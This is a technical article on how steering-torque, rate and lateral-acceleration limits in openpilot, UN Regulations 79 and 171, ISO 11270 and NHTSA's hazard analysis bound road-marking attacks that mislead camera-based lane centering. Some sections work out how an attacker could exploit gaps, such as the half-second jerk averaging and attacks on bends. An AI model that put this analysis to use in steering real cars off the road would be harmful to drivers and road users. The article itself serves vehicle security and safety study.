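# Steering torque and lateral acceleration limits as a bound on attacks against lane keeping

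## How a misread lane becomes a turn of the wheel, and where limits apply

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car continuously to hold it in the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. Toyota, Honda, Tesla, GM and Volvo sell cars with versions of it, most of which use a front camera to find the lane. In a misdirection attack, someone alters the road surface or its markings with paint, stickers or a printed patch so that the car detects a lane or path that is not there and steers to follow it.

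The steering command passes through several limits before it reaches the tyres. These cap how hard the power steering may push, how fast the wheel may turn, and how much sideways acceleration may result. They apply regardless of the camera's input, so an attacker who controls the camera's view is still restricted in how hard and how fast they can make the car turn. The limits may slow the car's drift enough for the driver to correct it, or they may only slightly delay its departure from the lane.

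ISO 11270 (*Intelligent transport systems*, 2014), the international standard for lane-keeping assistance on highways, divides such a system into a part that recognises where the car is in its lane and a part that influences its sideways movement. A misdirection attack corrupts the first part, and the limits on steering torque and lateral acceleration apply to the second. The standard states that these systems do not prevent lane departures, and it leaves responsibility with the driver.

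### From camera frame to tyre

Attack researchers have mostly studied openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, because its code is public. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) focuses mainly on version 0.7.0, from December 2019, and describes its steering chain in some detail.

A neural network takes in a camera frame and some memory of earlier frames, and outputs a left lane line, a right lane line and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points spaced 1 m apart ahead of the car. The software fits a cubic curve to each and takes a confidence-weighted average of the three as the desired path. A model predictive controller (an optimiser that plans the next stretch of driving) then computes the steering angle that best keeps the car on that path, given its speed and current angle. Each cycle takes 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 1.5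 m.

The last software stage runs faster, at 100 steps a second, and moves the steering angle towards the desired one by at most 0.25° per step. This is the first limit in the chain on an attacker, and it severely restricts the effect of a single frame. If one deceived frame produces a demand for 90° of steering, the angle changes by at most 1.25° in the five control steps before the next frame arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that the car moves sideways by up to 0.3 mm in that time at 45 mph, and simple steering geometry gives about the same answer. An attack therefore has to deceive the network frame after frame, even though each wrong command moves the camera before the next frame is taken.

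The command next passes through the panda, an interface board with its own microcontroller and safety code, on its way to the CAN bus, the car's internal data network. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes the panda's checks as an extra layer on top of the car maker's built-in protection. That built-in protection sits in the electric power steering (EPS), the motor and controller that turn the wheels. Many cars also smooth the command inside the EPS, according to the notes to *commaSteeringControl* (2023), comma.ai's dataset of roughly 12,500 hours of steering measurements.

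Then the front tyres turn and the road pushes the car sideways. The last limit is tyre grip, at very roughly 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration on dry asphalt and far less on ice. It doesn't work as a safeguard because a car that reaches it is already sliding. Factory lane centering goes through the same general steps without the panda.

The front half of openpilot's chain has changed considerably since 2019. The release notes *openpilot 0.10*, from 2025, report that the separate path optimiser is gone and that the network now outputs a trajectory starting from the car's current position. According to *openpilot 0.11*, from 2026, lane lines and road edges are now used only for display. A third-party reading of the code, *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* (2026), describes the network's steering output as a desired curvature, which a 100 Hz controller converts into a command for the particular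 car. So a false lane line affects steering in a current version only if it changes the predicted path. The back half of the chain still runs from the controller through panda and the EPS to the tyres.

### What the attack changes and what it leaves alone

A patch on the road changes the lane estimate or the predicted path, which changes the requested steering. It does not affect the panda, the EPS firmware, the brake pedal or the code that caps the request. It also does not affect the car's speed measurement, which many steering limits depend on. An attacker who broke into the CAN bus could attack all of these, but that is different and harder.

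*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* concludes from this separation that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network. That is right in the sense that a wrong network output cannot push the command past the caps. But the caps only compare the command with fixed thresholds. They have no information about where the lane is, so a wrong command below the thresholds passes just as a correct one would. Any protection against such a command has to come from the thresholds being low enough.

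The wrong command can also occur without an attacker. comma.ai's page *Limitations* warns that unexpected steering may occur, and lists tar marks, shadows, road cracks and worn or crossing lane markings among the things that can impair lane centering. An attack patch is a deliberately optimised version of such visual disturbances, and the same limits have to handle both.

### Lateral acceleration and lateral jerk

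Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration of the car, in metres per second squared. In a steady curve it equals speed squared divided by the radius of the curve:

a = v² / R

A car that takes a motorway exit ramp of 100 m radius at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has a lateral acceleration of about 1.9 m/s², or a fifth of gravity, which is enough for passengers to feel themselves lean.

Lateral jerk is the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, in m/s³. A standing bus passenger can brace if the driver eases into a bend over two or three seconds, but stumbles if the driver swings into it in half a second. The lateral acceleration reaches the same level both times, but the jerk is about five times higher in the second case. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)* lists a target of 0.1 g/s (about 1 m/s³) for safety in curves and cites UN Regulation 79, the rule on steering equipment, for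 a value of 0.5 g/s (about 5 m/s³).

Lateral jerk and acceleration both matter because jerk accumulates into acceleration, acceleration into sideways speed, and sideways speed into distance from the lane centre. A cap on either one slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the car can eventually move.

A cap on lateral acceleration can let an attack push a car out of its lane faster on a bend than on a straight road, because the cap normally applies to the car's total lateral acceleration rather than its acceleration relative to the lane. Suppose the cap is 3 m/s² and the bend itself needs 2 m/s² towards the inside. An attack towards the inside can add only 1 m/s². An attack towards the outside can remove the 2 m/s² that the bend needs and then add 3 m/s² the other way, so the car accelerates away from its lane at up to 5 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² on a straight road.

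### Torque, angle and curvature commands

What a limit actually restricts depends on what kind of command the EPS accepts.

A torque command sets how hard the steering motor pushes, and the wheel settles where that push balances the tyres' tendency to straighten. The tyres tend to straighten because the sideways force on them acts slightly behind the centre of the contact patch. This force is proportional to lateral acceleration, so a cap on torque approximately caps lateral acceleration at any speed. The relation is only approximate because steering friction and road banking disturb it, and *commaSteeringControl* notes that on some cars it is non-linear and varies with speed. openpilot steers most of its supported cars with torque commands.

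With an angle command, the software specifies a wheel position and the electric power steering (EPS) supplies the torque needed to reach it, within its own limits. UniBw Munich's *Lateral Control*, which describes a university research car, gives an example of an EPS unit that accepts both torque and angle commands. A curvature command is similar, but it specifies the curvature of the path (one divided by the radius), which the car converts to a wheel position.

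For these two kinds of command a fixed cap is a poor safeguard, because the same wheel angle produces much more lateral acceleration at high speed. Turning the steering wheel of a 2017 Toyota RAV4 (wheelbase 2.65 m, steering ratio about 16.9) by 10° puts the car on a curve of about 256 m radius. The lateral acceleration is then 1.6 m/s² at 20 m/s (45 mph) and 3.3 m/s² at 29 m/s (65 mph). These figures come from geometry alone and somewhat overstate the effect, since tyres slip; openpilot's own conversion, in *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model*, allows for tyre slip and road roll. The usual remedy is to make the cap depend on speed. *Steering Command Limiting For Safe Autonomous Automobile Operation* (2020), a patent application, describes a method that sets a maximum lateral acceleration, uses the current speed and a model of the car to convert it into a maximum steering-wheel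 angle, and reduces any larger command to that angle.

*openpilot 0.11* describes an on-screen arc that shows how close the car is to its steering limits. This is simple to calculate for torque cars, because both the current torque and the maximum are known. For angle cars, the maximum changes with speed, so openpilot instead uses lateral acceleration to estimate how close the car is to its limit.

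Limits can also apply to either size or rate, with a size limit capping the torque, angle or acceleration itself and a rate limit capping how fast it may change. *Program Listing for File dispatch.hpp*, from the documentation of the open-source Robot Operating System (ROS), describes a steering message that separates the two, with a torque, angle, curvature or yaw-rate command in one field and the permitted rate in another. The rate field has a setting for no limit.

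The 0.25° step in openpilot 0.7.0 is a rate limit of 25° per second, so the wheel needs 0.4 seconds to reach the 10° of the example above. If nothing else intervened, the wheel would be at 25° after a full second. At 65 mph, the same geometry then gives a lateral acceleration of about 8 m/s², which is roughly where tyres lose grip on a dry road. A rate limit therefore only delays a violent turn unless there is also a size limit. With a size limit alone, the car could reach the full permitted acceleration almost at once.

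The 0.25° angle step probably describes the researchers' model of the vehicle better than the message a real RAV4 receives, because openpilot's later code treats the 2016–18 RAV4 as a car steered by torque commands.

### The lane margin

How much drift is too much depends first on how much room there is. The lane margin is the distance a centred car can move sideways before it touches the lane line:

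lane margin = (lane width − car width) / 2

Sato and colleagues calculate this margin for the RAV4, which is about 2.13 m wide including its mirrors. On a US highway with 3.6 m lanes, the margin is (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m. On a narrow local road with 2.7 m lanes, it is (2.7 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.285 m.

These numbers are slightly strict because the mirrors stick out further than the wheels, so the tyres are still inside the line when the margin runs out. But they apply only to a centred car. A car that is already 20 cm to the left has 20 cm less margin on that side, which is most of the margin on the local road.

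### Recoverable, or only later

Comparing the drift with the margin is not quite enough. When the driver finally turns the wheel back, the car is still moving sideways, and stopping that movement takes further distance. A limit makes an attack recoverable only if

d + u² / (2b) ≤ S

where d is the deviation at the end of the driver's reaction time, u is the sideways speed at that moment, b is the lateral acceleration with which the driver steers back, and S is the space available. If the sum is larger than S, the limit has only delayed the lane departure.

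The second term is easy to underestimate. With a correction of 2 m/s², a car drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s moves another 6 cm before the drift stops. If it is drifting at 2 m/s, it moves another metre, which is more than the highway margin. Real corrections take more room because the driver cannot reverse the steering instantly.

Sato and colleagues use a simpler test, counting an attack as successful if the car covers the lane margin within 2.5 seconds, their figure for the driver's reaction time. This test can err in both directions. Suppose the car is 10 cm short of the line when the driver acts, but is moving towards it at 1 m/s and needs 25 cm to stop its sideways movement. The attack counts as a failure, although the car will cross the line. The test also counts an attack as successful if the car touches the line next to an empty hard shoulder, even though it hits nothing. The right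 value of S depends on what lies beyond the line, and may be very small on a two-lane road with oncoming trucks.

comma.ai states its own design aim in similar terms. Its documentation page *Safety* requires that the car must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely, and a footnote translates the limits into 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a 1 m deviation. One metre is more than either of the RAV4's margins.

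Even a limit that fails the test makes the attack harder, because the car takes longer to reach the line. At 65 mph, for every extra half second, the system must keep detecting the false lane over another 14.5 m of road.

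## What UN Regulation 79 and related standards permit

UN Regulation 79 is the international rule on steering equipment. Before a car maker can sell a new model in a country that applies the regulation, an authority must approve the model's steering, usually after a testing organisation (a "Technical Service") has driven a sample vehicle and reviewed the maker's documents. The regulation sorts automatic steering into categories. Lane centering with a supervising driver falls under category B1, which covers functions that help the driver keep the car in the chosen lane.

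The B1 limits below come from *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), a consolidated text that includes amendments up to the 03 series. Newer versions exist. *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the changes up to 2023, and the site also lists those that came into force up to September 2025. None of the summaries mentions a new value for lateral acceleration, jerk or override force. In March 2026, the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted a 05 series, which is about automated vehicles and remote parking, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

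### The limits on lateral acceleration

The manufacturer declares a maximum lateral acceleration for each speed band. On any curve that needs less than this, the system must keep the car from crossing a lane marking, as long as conditions are within the boundaries that the manufacturer has also declared. The regulation restricts what the manufacturer may declare:

| Vehicles | Speed (km/h) | Lowest maximum a maker may declare (m/s²) | Highest maximum a maker may declare (m/s²) |
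|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and light vans (M1, N1) | 10–60 | 0 | 3 |
| | over 60, up to 100 | 0.5 | 3 |
| | over 100, up to 130 | 0.8 | 3 |
| | over 130 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Buses and heavier trucks (M2, M3, N2, N3) | 10–30 | 0 | 2.5 |
| | over 30, up to 60 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| | over 60 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The 3 m/s² figure is an upper limit, so a manufacturer could declare 0.8 m/s² at 130 km/h and still comply. At that speed, 0.8 m/s² is enough for a curve of about 1,630 m radius, a gentle motorway bend, while 3 m/s² is enough for one of about 435 m. A misdirection attack could therefore turn one approved car almost four times as hard as another at the same speed.

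A system may exceed its declared maximum lateral acceleration by up to 0.3 m/s², but not the ceiling in the table. A car with a declared maximum of 1.0 m/s² should not exceed 1.3 m/s², even if its camera indicates a much tighter bend. Amendments from 2020 added further measurement tolerances, so a current car may be allowed brief readings slightly above 3 m/s².

In lane keeping, the regulation caps the car's total lateral acceleration. For lane changes that the driver commands with the indicator (category C), the total must stay within the table, and the manoeuvre may add at most 1 m/s² to the lateral acceleration that the lane's curvature requires. An attack that steers the car into the next lane produces much the same movement, but the 1 m/s² cap does not apply because the system is still running lane keeping. Extending that cap to lane keeping would help less than it seems, because the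 car normally gets the lane's curvature from the same camera that the attacker is deceiving.

The B1 rules do not limit how far the car may move sideways, but the regulation does set a limit for emergency steering, which swerves the car to avoid a collision. Where a lane marking is missing, the swerve may shift the car at most 0.75 m on that side, almost exactly the RAV4's highway lane margin of 0.735 m.

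Many cars also have a lane-departure function that steers briefly when the car is about to cross a line. The regulation treats this as a "corrective steering function" and requires warnings and an override force of at most 50 N, but sets no numerical limit on its lateral acceleration or jerk. If a false line triggers this function instead of lane centering, the 3 m/s² ceiling for category B1 does not apply.

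### What the half-second average allows

The jerk rule for B1 is that the moving average, over half a second, of the lateral jerk generated by the system must not exceed 5 m/s³. The average jerk over half a second is just the change in lateral acceleration divided by 0.5 s:

[a(t) − a(t − 0.5 s)] / 0.5 s ≤ 5 m/s³

Lateral acceleration may change by at most 2.5 m/s² between any two moments half a second apart. The rule does not restrict how it changes within that half second.

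If the lateral acceleration rises evenly, the car needs 0.6 seconds to get from zero to 3 m/s². But because the rule limits the average jerk over half a second, the acceleration can also jump to 2.5 m/s² at once, hold there for half a second, and then rise to 3 m/s². A perfect jump is impossible, but a steering motor can get fairly close. By the simple geometry used earlier for the RAV4, 2.5 m/s² at 65 mph takes about 7.6° of steering-wheel angle, which a wheel turning at 76° per second covers in a tenth of a second. The car still complies even though its momentary jerk is 25 m/s³, five times the rule's limit of 5 m/s³ on the average.

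The same allowance matters more on a bend. If the bend requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² towards the inside, the system may drop that entirely and add 0.5 m/s² towards the outside within a moment, so the car begins to curve away from the bend.

One practical reason for averaging jerk is that testers calculate it from measured acceleration, and every bump in the road produces a spike. There was some disagreement about how much to smooth the measurements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany and South Korea proposed changes to the test rules in February 2018, after the first experience with them, and the working party later asked for more work because of concerns about how filtering would affect tolerances and how results are interpreted. The 2020 amendments set a minimum sampling rate of 100 Hz and specified the filter for lateral acceleration.

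### The override force

The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 N at the rim of the wheel, which is 9.5 N·m of torque on a wheel of 19 cm radius. The same limit applies to lane changes, corrective steering and emergency steering.

This rule guarantees that an ordinary driver is strong enough to take over, but it doesn't address how quickly the driver notices that something is wrong. It also doesn't directly cap the steering motor's torque. A manufacturer can comply by keeping the motor weak, or by having the system detect the driver's effort and reduce its torque. With the second design, the motor could apply more than 50 N at the rim as long as nobody is holding the wheel.

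The physical test of this rule is fairly mild. The car drives hands-free through a curve that requires 80 to 90% of the *lowest* maximum lateral acceleration in the table, and the driver then steers out of the lane while an instrument records the force. At 100–130 km/h, this is only 0.64 to 0.72 m/s². Below 60 km/h, the table's lowest value is zero, so the test road is effectively straight. For harder cornering, where the motor may be working closer to its limit, the manufacturer has to show compliance through documents.

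### How authorities test compliance

The tests take place on flat, dry asphalt or concrete with good grip. The lane must be at least 3.5 m wide, with markings in good condition, and visibility must allow safe driving at the test speed.

In the basic lane-keeping test, the car drives through a marked curve at constant speed with nobody touching the wheel. The curve requires 80 to 90% of the car's declared maximum lateral acceleration. The car passes if it crosses no lane marking and stays within the jerk limit.

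Another test more closely resembles an attack. The Technical Service picks a speed and curve radius that would push the car more than 0.3 m/s² above its declared maximum lateral acceleration, and checks that the recorded acceleration stays within the limits. This is decent evidence that the cap holds when following the lane would exceed it. But the lane in the test is real and the camera detects it correctly. The regulation also doesn't specify where in the system the cap must be. A manufacturer could get the same passing result with either a hard limit in the power steering, which would also hold against a false lane, or lane-detection software that doesn't report very tight curves, which might not.

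In these tests, only emergency steering is tested with an object that resembles an attack patch. The car drives towards a plastic sheet lying in its path, 0.8 m wide, 2 m long, less than 3 mm thick and in a colour that contrasts with the road. The car passes if the emergency function does not react. Lane keeping is not tested with such a sheet or with misleading paint.

The approval also includes an audit of the electronics. The manufacturer must supply a hazard analysis, and the Technical Service simulates a failure in at least one unit by feeding in the signals that a faulty unit would send. It does not have to simulate several failures at once. A car that follows a false lane has no faulty unit, so this check would normally miss the problem. A broader requirement that the system must not create safety-critical risks even when it is free of faults arguably covers false lanes, but the regulation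 sets no specific test for it.

One of the required warnings has the same weakness. The system must alert the driver with a light and with a sound or vibration when the car reaches its maximum lateral acceleration and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking while the driver isn't steering. During a misdirection attack, the system may calculate that the car is well inside its lane and therefore not give the alert.

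The rules also affect whether the driver's hands are on the wheel when an attack begins. A B1 system must show a visual warning after at most 15 seconds of hands-free driving and sound an alarm after at most 30. It must switch off within 30 seconds of the alarm starting, so a compliant car can steer itself for up to a minute with the driver's hands off the wheel.

### What the drafters wanted the limits to do

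According to the text, the B1 limits are meant to suppress excessive steering interventions, so that the driver can still steer and the car does not behave unexpectedly. All the figures serve this purpose, because a driver can easily overrule a system that steers weakly and gradually. The principle that the driver can always override the system is older than the figures. It appears in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation No 79* (2008), which predates category B1.

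The stated reasons do not include security against attack, though the regulation has a few provisions against tampering elsewhere. For instance, makers of remote parking systems must explain how they prevent unauthorised activation. A separate UN task force was working on cyber security while the steering rules were being drafted. In August 2017 it received a Dutch draft of software provisions for Regulation 79, which is listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*.

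Under the introduction to UN Regulation 79, systems that steer by external signals, such as those from roadside beacons or active features in the road surface, do not receive general approval. The reasons were concerns about who would be responsible for controlling the car and the lack of agreed data protocols. Systems may, however, use "passive infrastructure features" to keep the car on its path. Lane markings and an attacker's paint are both passive features, so the ban on external signals does not cover a misdirection attack.

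The limits still restrain an attacker, but the drafters chose the values with a driver and an overactive lane keeping system in mind. There is no sign that anyone checked them against an attacker who tries to make the most of the lateral acceleration they permit.

### Regulation 171, Regulation 157 and ISO 11270

Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which control both steering and speed while the driver supervises. It came into force in September 2024 for systems that go beyond what Regulation 79 allows. A lane-centering function approved under Regulation 79 stays outside Regulation 171, even when it runs together with cruise control, unless the manufacturer declares it part of a driver control assistance system.

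*UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) repeats most of the usual limits but allows an exception to the 3 m/s² limit on lateral acceleration. In cars and light vans, the system may exceed that value within its lane if it informs the driver visually, no inattention warning is active, the vehicle is at or below the speed limit the system has determined, and the vehicle remains predictable and controllable. The regulation gives no maximum for this exception.

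| Rule | Lateral acceleration, cars | Lateral jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, lane keeping | at most 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³, half-second average |
| Regulation 79, lane change | 1 m/s² on top of the lane's curvature, at most 3 m/s² in total | 5 m/s³, half-second average |
| Regulation 171, lane keeping | at most 3 m/s², more under conditions | 5 m/s³, half-second average |
| Regulation 171, lane change | 1.5 m/s² on top of the lane's curvature, 3.5 m/s² in total, as a design requirement | 5 m/s³, half-second average |
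| ISO 11270, lane keeping | at most 3 m/s² | 5 m/s³ |

In exchange, Regulation 171 explicitly requires, as Regulation 79 does not, that the maker design the system so that its control actions remain controllable by the driver, taking the driver's reaction time into account. "Limiting the system's steering output" is the first item on a list of possible ways to do this. The requirement comes very close to a test of whether the driver can recover from a drift, but the regulation sets no reaction time or permitted deviation, so the authority has to judge the design the maker proposes.

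The audit is also better suited to assessing false lanes. It must cover risks that a fault-free system creates because of a "wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", as well as cyber-attacks that affect safety. A misdirection attack fits the first description well. It is unclear whether painting a road counts as a cyber-attack, since the regulation doesn't define the term. The physical tests may include artificially induced errors and a drive on public roads, so an authority could probably test a misleading marking, though it isn't required to.

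Regulation 171 also has stricter rules on driver attention. The system must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after 5 seconds with hands off, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road, and it must react when the driver has looked away for 5 seconds. The override limit is still 50 N.

Recent amendments to UN R171 are loosening the hands-on requirement. A 01 series, adopted in 2025, contains provisions for omitting hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft 02 series that extends hands-off driving further. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative had reservations, thinking the draft might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. An April 2026 proposal would let systems withhold hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs,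 2026). If the steering limits stay the same while drivers take their hands off the wheel, those limits give less protection, because drivers need longer to start correcting.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping. A text from UNECE, the UN commission that manages these rules, describes the active system as "in primary control of the vehicle" on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Because the driver may stop supervising, the argument that gentle steering leaves the driver time to correct mostly no longer applies, and the system itself has to detect that the lane is false.

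ISO 11270 sets the same two main limits for lane keeping as Regulation 79. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

### Where the rules apply

Each UN regulation binds the countries that have joined a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules and chosen to apply that regulation. These countries recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025) lists 51 parties applying Regulation 79 at a vote in March 2026, including the EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan. The United Nations treaty record lists 40, so their counting methods evidently differ. GlobalAutoRegs lists 61 parties for Regulation 171.

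Some countries accept the UN rules as an alternative to their own. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) treats the technical requirements of Regulation 79, up to the 02 series, as equivalent to its own. The *adr 90 01 consultation draft* would extend this to the 03 series.

Approval applies to the vehicle as the manufacturer submits it. If an owner later installs openpilot, no authority has examined that steering software as part of the approval, and comma.ai chooses its limits.

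China is not a party to the 1958 agreement and writes its own standards. Its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance in September 2025. It is not clear whether the draft limits lateral acceleration or jerk to values comparable to the UN limits.

The United States is also outside the agreement. Car makers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which sets a maximum lateral acceleration, jerk or override force for lane centering. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it has no legal limit to judge the steering by. A maker may well use the same steering software in Europe and America to save work, but no federal rule requires this, so how hard an American car's lane centering can steer depends on the limits its maker chose.

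## Torque limits that car makers build into power steering

Lane centering needs only a small part of the torque that power steering can deliver. The steering motor has to be strong enough to turn the front wheels of a stationary car, which takes far more torque than turning them on a highway. comma.ai puts the motor's power at around one horsepower and warns that the motor can apply more torque to the steering wheel than the driver can. If lane-centering software could use all of that torque, a driver might be unable to hold the wheel against a wrong command.

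Car makers provide a separate type of steering request for driver assistance, and the controller of the electric power steering (EPS) accepts these requests only up to a small torque. This maximum usually depends on the car's speed. Many EPS units also limit how fast the torque can change.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for NHTSA, gives ±3 N·m as an example of such a limit. If measured at the steering wheel, that torque equals a force of about 16 N at the rim of a wheel with a 19 cm radius. This is roughly the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water, and about a third of the 50 N that UN Regulation 79 allows. Almost any driver holding the wheel can overcome it.

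The limit also restricts which curves the car can follow. Mercedes-Benz warns in its owner's information that Active Steering Assist has limited steering torque, which is sometimes not enough to keep the car in its lane. To handle sharper bends, a manufacturer has to allow more torque. Unless the limit also depends on the road, a misdirection attack on a straight road can then use all the torque allowed for the sharpest bend.

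### Steering at speed with parking torque

Many cars can park themselves, and their electric power steering accepts much larger torques when parking because the car is barely moving. comma.ai tried a Prius's parking mode at speed on a closed airstrip. When the testers deliberately injected bad commands, one of them thought the car was going to flip.

This is one person's impression, with no measurements of torque or acceleration, but the explanation is plausible. Parking can take far more torque than any steering correction on a highway. comma.ai concluded that the torque available at highway speed would be effectively unlimited, and that the car could leave the road or roll over before even an attentive driver reacted. Switching off on detecting the driver's effort on the wheel would not help, because the car would already be out of control.

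comma.ai also concluded that safety code outside the EPS could not make this safe. Such code would have to rely on the car's steering-angle sensor, which the manufacturer did not design for that job and which can fail in many ways. The EPS can work out how fast the wheel is turning from the way it drives its own motor. This makes the EPS limit hard to replace with an external check such as the one in openpilot's panda.

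A misdirection attack can't switch the EPS into parking mode, because the deceived software still sends an ordinary driver-assistance request. openpilot's official version steers only through these requests.

### Documented limits

Car makers rarely publish their limits as numbers. Most figures come from people who have studied the cars' internal messages and behaviour, especially openpilot's developers. The website opendbc, which lists technical data for cars that openpilot supports, gives a maximum lateral acceleration for each of several models.

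| Car | Limit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz with Active Steering Assist | limited torque, no number | manufacturer |
| GM cars | 3 N·m of torque | openpilot's developers |
| Recent Toyota Camry and RAV4 | about 1,500 torque units per second | openpilot's developers, by observation |
| Some Subarus | wheel speed of about 25° per second | openpilot's developers, an estimate |
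| Volkswagen Golf, 2015–20 | about 1.58 m/s² | opendbc |
| Volkswagen Passat, 2015–22 | about 1.71 m/s² | opendbc |
| Volkswagen Caddy, 2019 | about 1.20 m/s² | opendbc |
| Chevrolet Bolt EV, 2022–23 | about 2.00 m/s² | opendbc |

The Toyota figure is in the car's internal units. openpilot requests at most 1,500 of them, so the EPS takes about a second to go from no torque to that maximum, and about two seconds to go from full torque on one side to full torque on the other. The UN jerk rule would allow a jump within a tenth of a second, so an attack on one of these cars starts more gently than the regulation requires.

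The Subaru figure is less certain. openpilot's developers treat 25° per second as the approximate steering rate above which the EPS may report a fault, but they suspect the real limit is on the total change in steering angle over a longer period. If so, an attack could briefly turn the wheel faster than 25° per second without causing a fault.

The lateral accelerations are all well below the UN ceiling of 3 m/s². But they depend on both how much torque openpilot requests and how much the EPS accepts, so the factory lane centering in the same car may be able to steer harder. The Bolt's figure is two-thirds higher than the Caddy's, so an attack that a Caddy driver can correct in time might succeed against a Bolt.

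### NHTSA's hazard analysis

Becker and colleagues analysed a generic lane-centering system rather than testing a particular car. They followed the concept phase of ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, in which engineers identify hazards before they design the system in detail.

They began by listing 24 functions of the system, such as detecting the left lane marking or calculating the steering torque. For each one, they considered what would happen if it were missing, too strong, too weak, intermittent, reversed, unrequested or stuck. This gave 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They then used systems-theoretic process analysis, which involves taking each command that the system or the driver gives and identifying situations in which it would be unsafe. This yielded 48 unsafe commands and 1,005 possible causes.

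Using the two methods together, Becker and colleagues identified five hazards. They gave each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts that prevent it. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, and hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and how well the driver or others could still avoid the harm. ISO 26262 calls this last factor controllability.

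| Hazard | ASIL, driver engaged | ASIL, driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Lane centering switches off unexpectedly | B | D |
| Control passes badly between driver and system | B | D |
| Lane centering obstructs other vehicle systems | B | D |

These ratings are for cars that control steering and speed together while the driver supervises. Becker and colleagues added the "not engaged" column because drivers can be expected to misuse such systems by looking away. Each hazard has a matching safety goal with the same ASIL. One such goal is to prevent excessive steering that takes the car out of its lane.

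When a car follows a false lane, the hazard is excessive steering, the only hazard rated D even with an engaged driver. The rating is probably this high partly because Becker and colleagues defined the hazard without assuming any limit on steering torque. A limit improves controllability. In the standard's table, a potentially fatal crash in a common driving situation is rated D if the driver can hardly control the car, C if the car is "normally controllable" and B if it is "simply controllable", so an effective torque limit could lower the rating by one or two levels. The limiter itself would then need strict development, because the lower rating depends on it.

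It is hard to decide which torques belong in which controllability class. Salih and Olawoyin (2020), in *Computation of Safety Architecture for Electric Power Steering System*, argue that the standard's definition of controllability is not fully mature, and propose a metric that assigns ranges of torque to the classes. This would make ratings more consistent between manufacturers. But classes based on torque alone would not account for the driver's attention or the space beside the car, which also determine whether the driver can recover.

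Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones from the five goals. Several directly restrict how much the system can steer. The system must limit its torque so that it does not significantly interfere with a driver who is taking over, and it must match the limit to the current driving situation. It must check that the calculated torque is valid and correct. If that torque exceeds the limit, the system must move to a safe state and notify the driver.

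This last requirement is stricter than cutting an excessive request down to the limit, which would let the car keep steering towards the false lane at full permitted torque. Under the requirement, an attack that demands too much torque could make the system switch off, although the driver would still have to stop the drift that had already begun. An attack that stays slightly below the limit would not make the system switch off.

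None of this binds car makers. Becker and colleagues present the requirements as examples, and state that they do not represent NHTSA's official position.

### Wrong but plausible lane data

The analysis covers component faults much better than deception. Becker and colleagues exclude sensor failures that don't result from malfunctioning electronics, and give perception failures and poor lighting as examples. A camera that works properly but detects a painted false lane falls under this exclusion. They say such cases need a separate analysis of the safety of the intended function, which covers the dangers of a system in which nothing is broken.

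NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018), however, lists "ghost markings" and the detection of markings where there are none as malfunctions, both leading to excessive steering. One of the additional requirements is that the system detect perception failures, including those caused by ghost markings, skid marks or debris. But the analysis doesn't explain how the system could tell a convincing false lane from a real one.

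The example tests for excessive steering include electromagnetic interference, corrupted calibration data, wrong motion-sensor readings and swapped left and right lane signals. None of the examples changes the road itself, but Becker and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, and a tester could add a false lane marking.

The appendices also treat the limits inconsistently. NHTSA counts it as hazardous if the system calculates a higher torque limit than the conditions justify, but not if it mistakes the road for a type that permits more steering authority, even though the second error could cause the first. If the system sets the torque limit according to the type of road its camera identifies, an attacker who misleads the camera might also be able to raise the limit. A limit that depends only on measured speed avoids this problem.

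### Why a torque limit is not a fixed acceleration limit

Torque and lateral acceleration are only roughly proportional. For a steady turn, a simple model is

a ≈ (M + D − F) / c + g·s

where a is the lateral acceleration, M is the torque from lane centering, D is the driver's torque (negative if the driver resists), F is steering friction, and c is the torque needed for each m/s² of lateral acceleration. The last term is gravity, g = 9.81 m/s², times the sideways slope of the road, s, which is positive if the road falls towards the side the car is steering to.

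If the Bolt's 2.0 m/s² corresponds to GM's 3 N·m limit on a level road with nobody holding the wheel, c is 1.5 N·m per m/s², ignoring friction.

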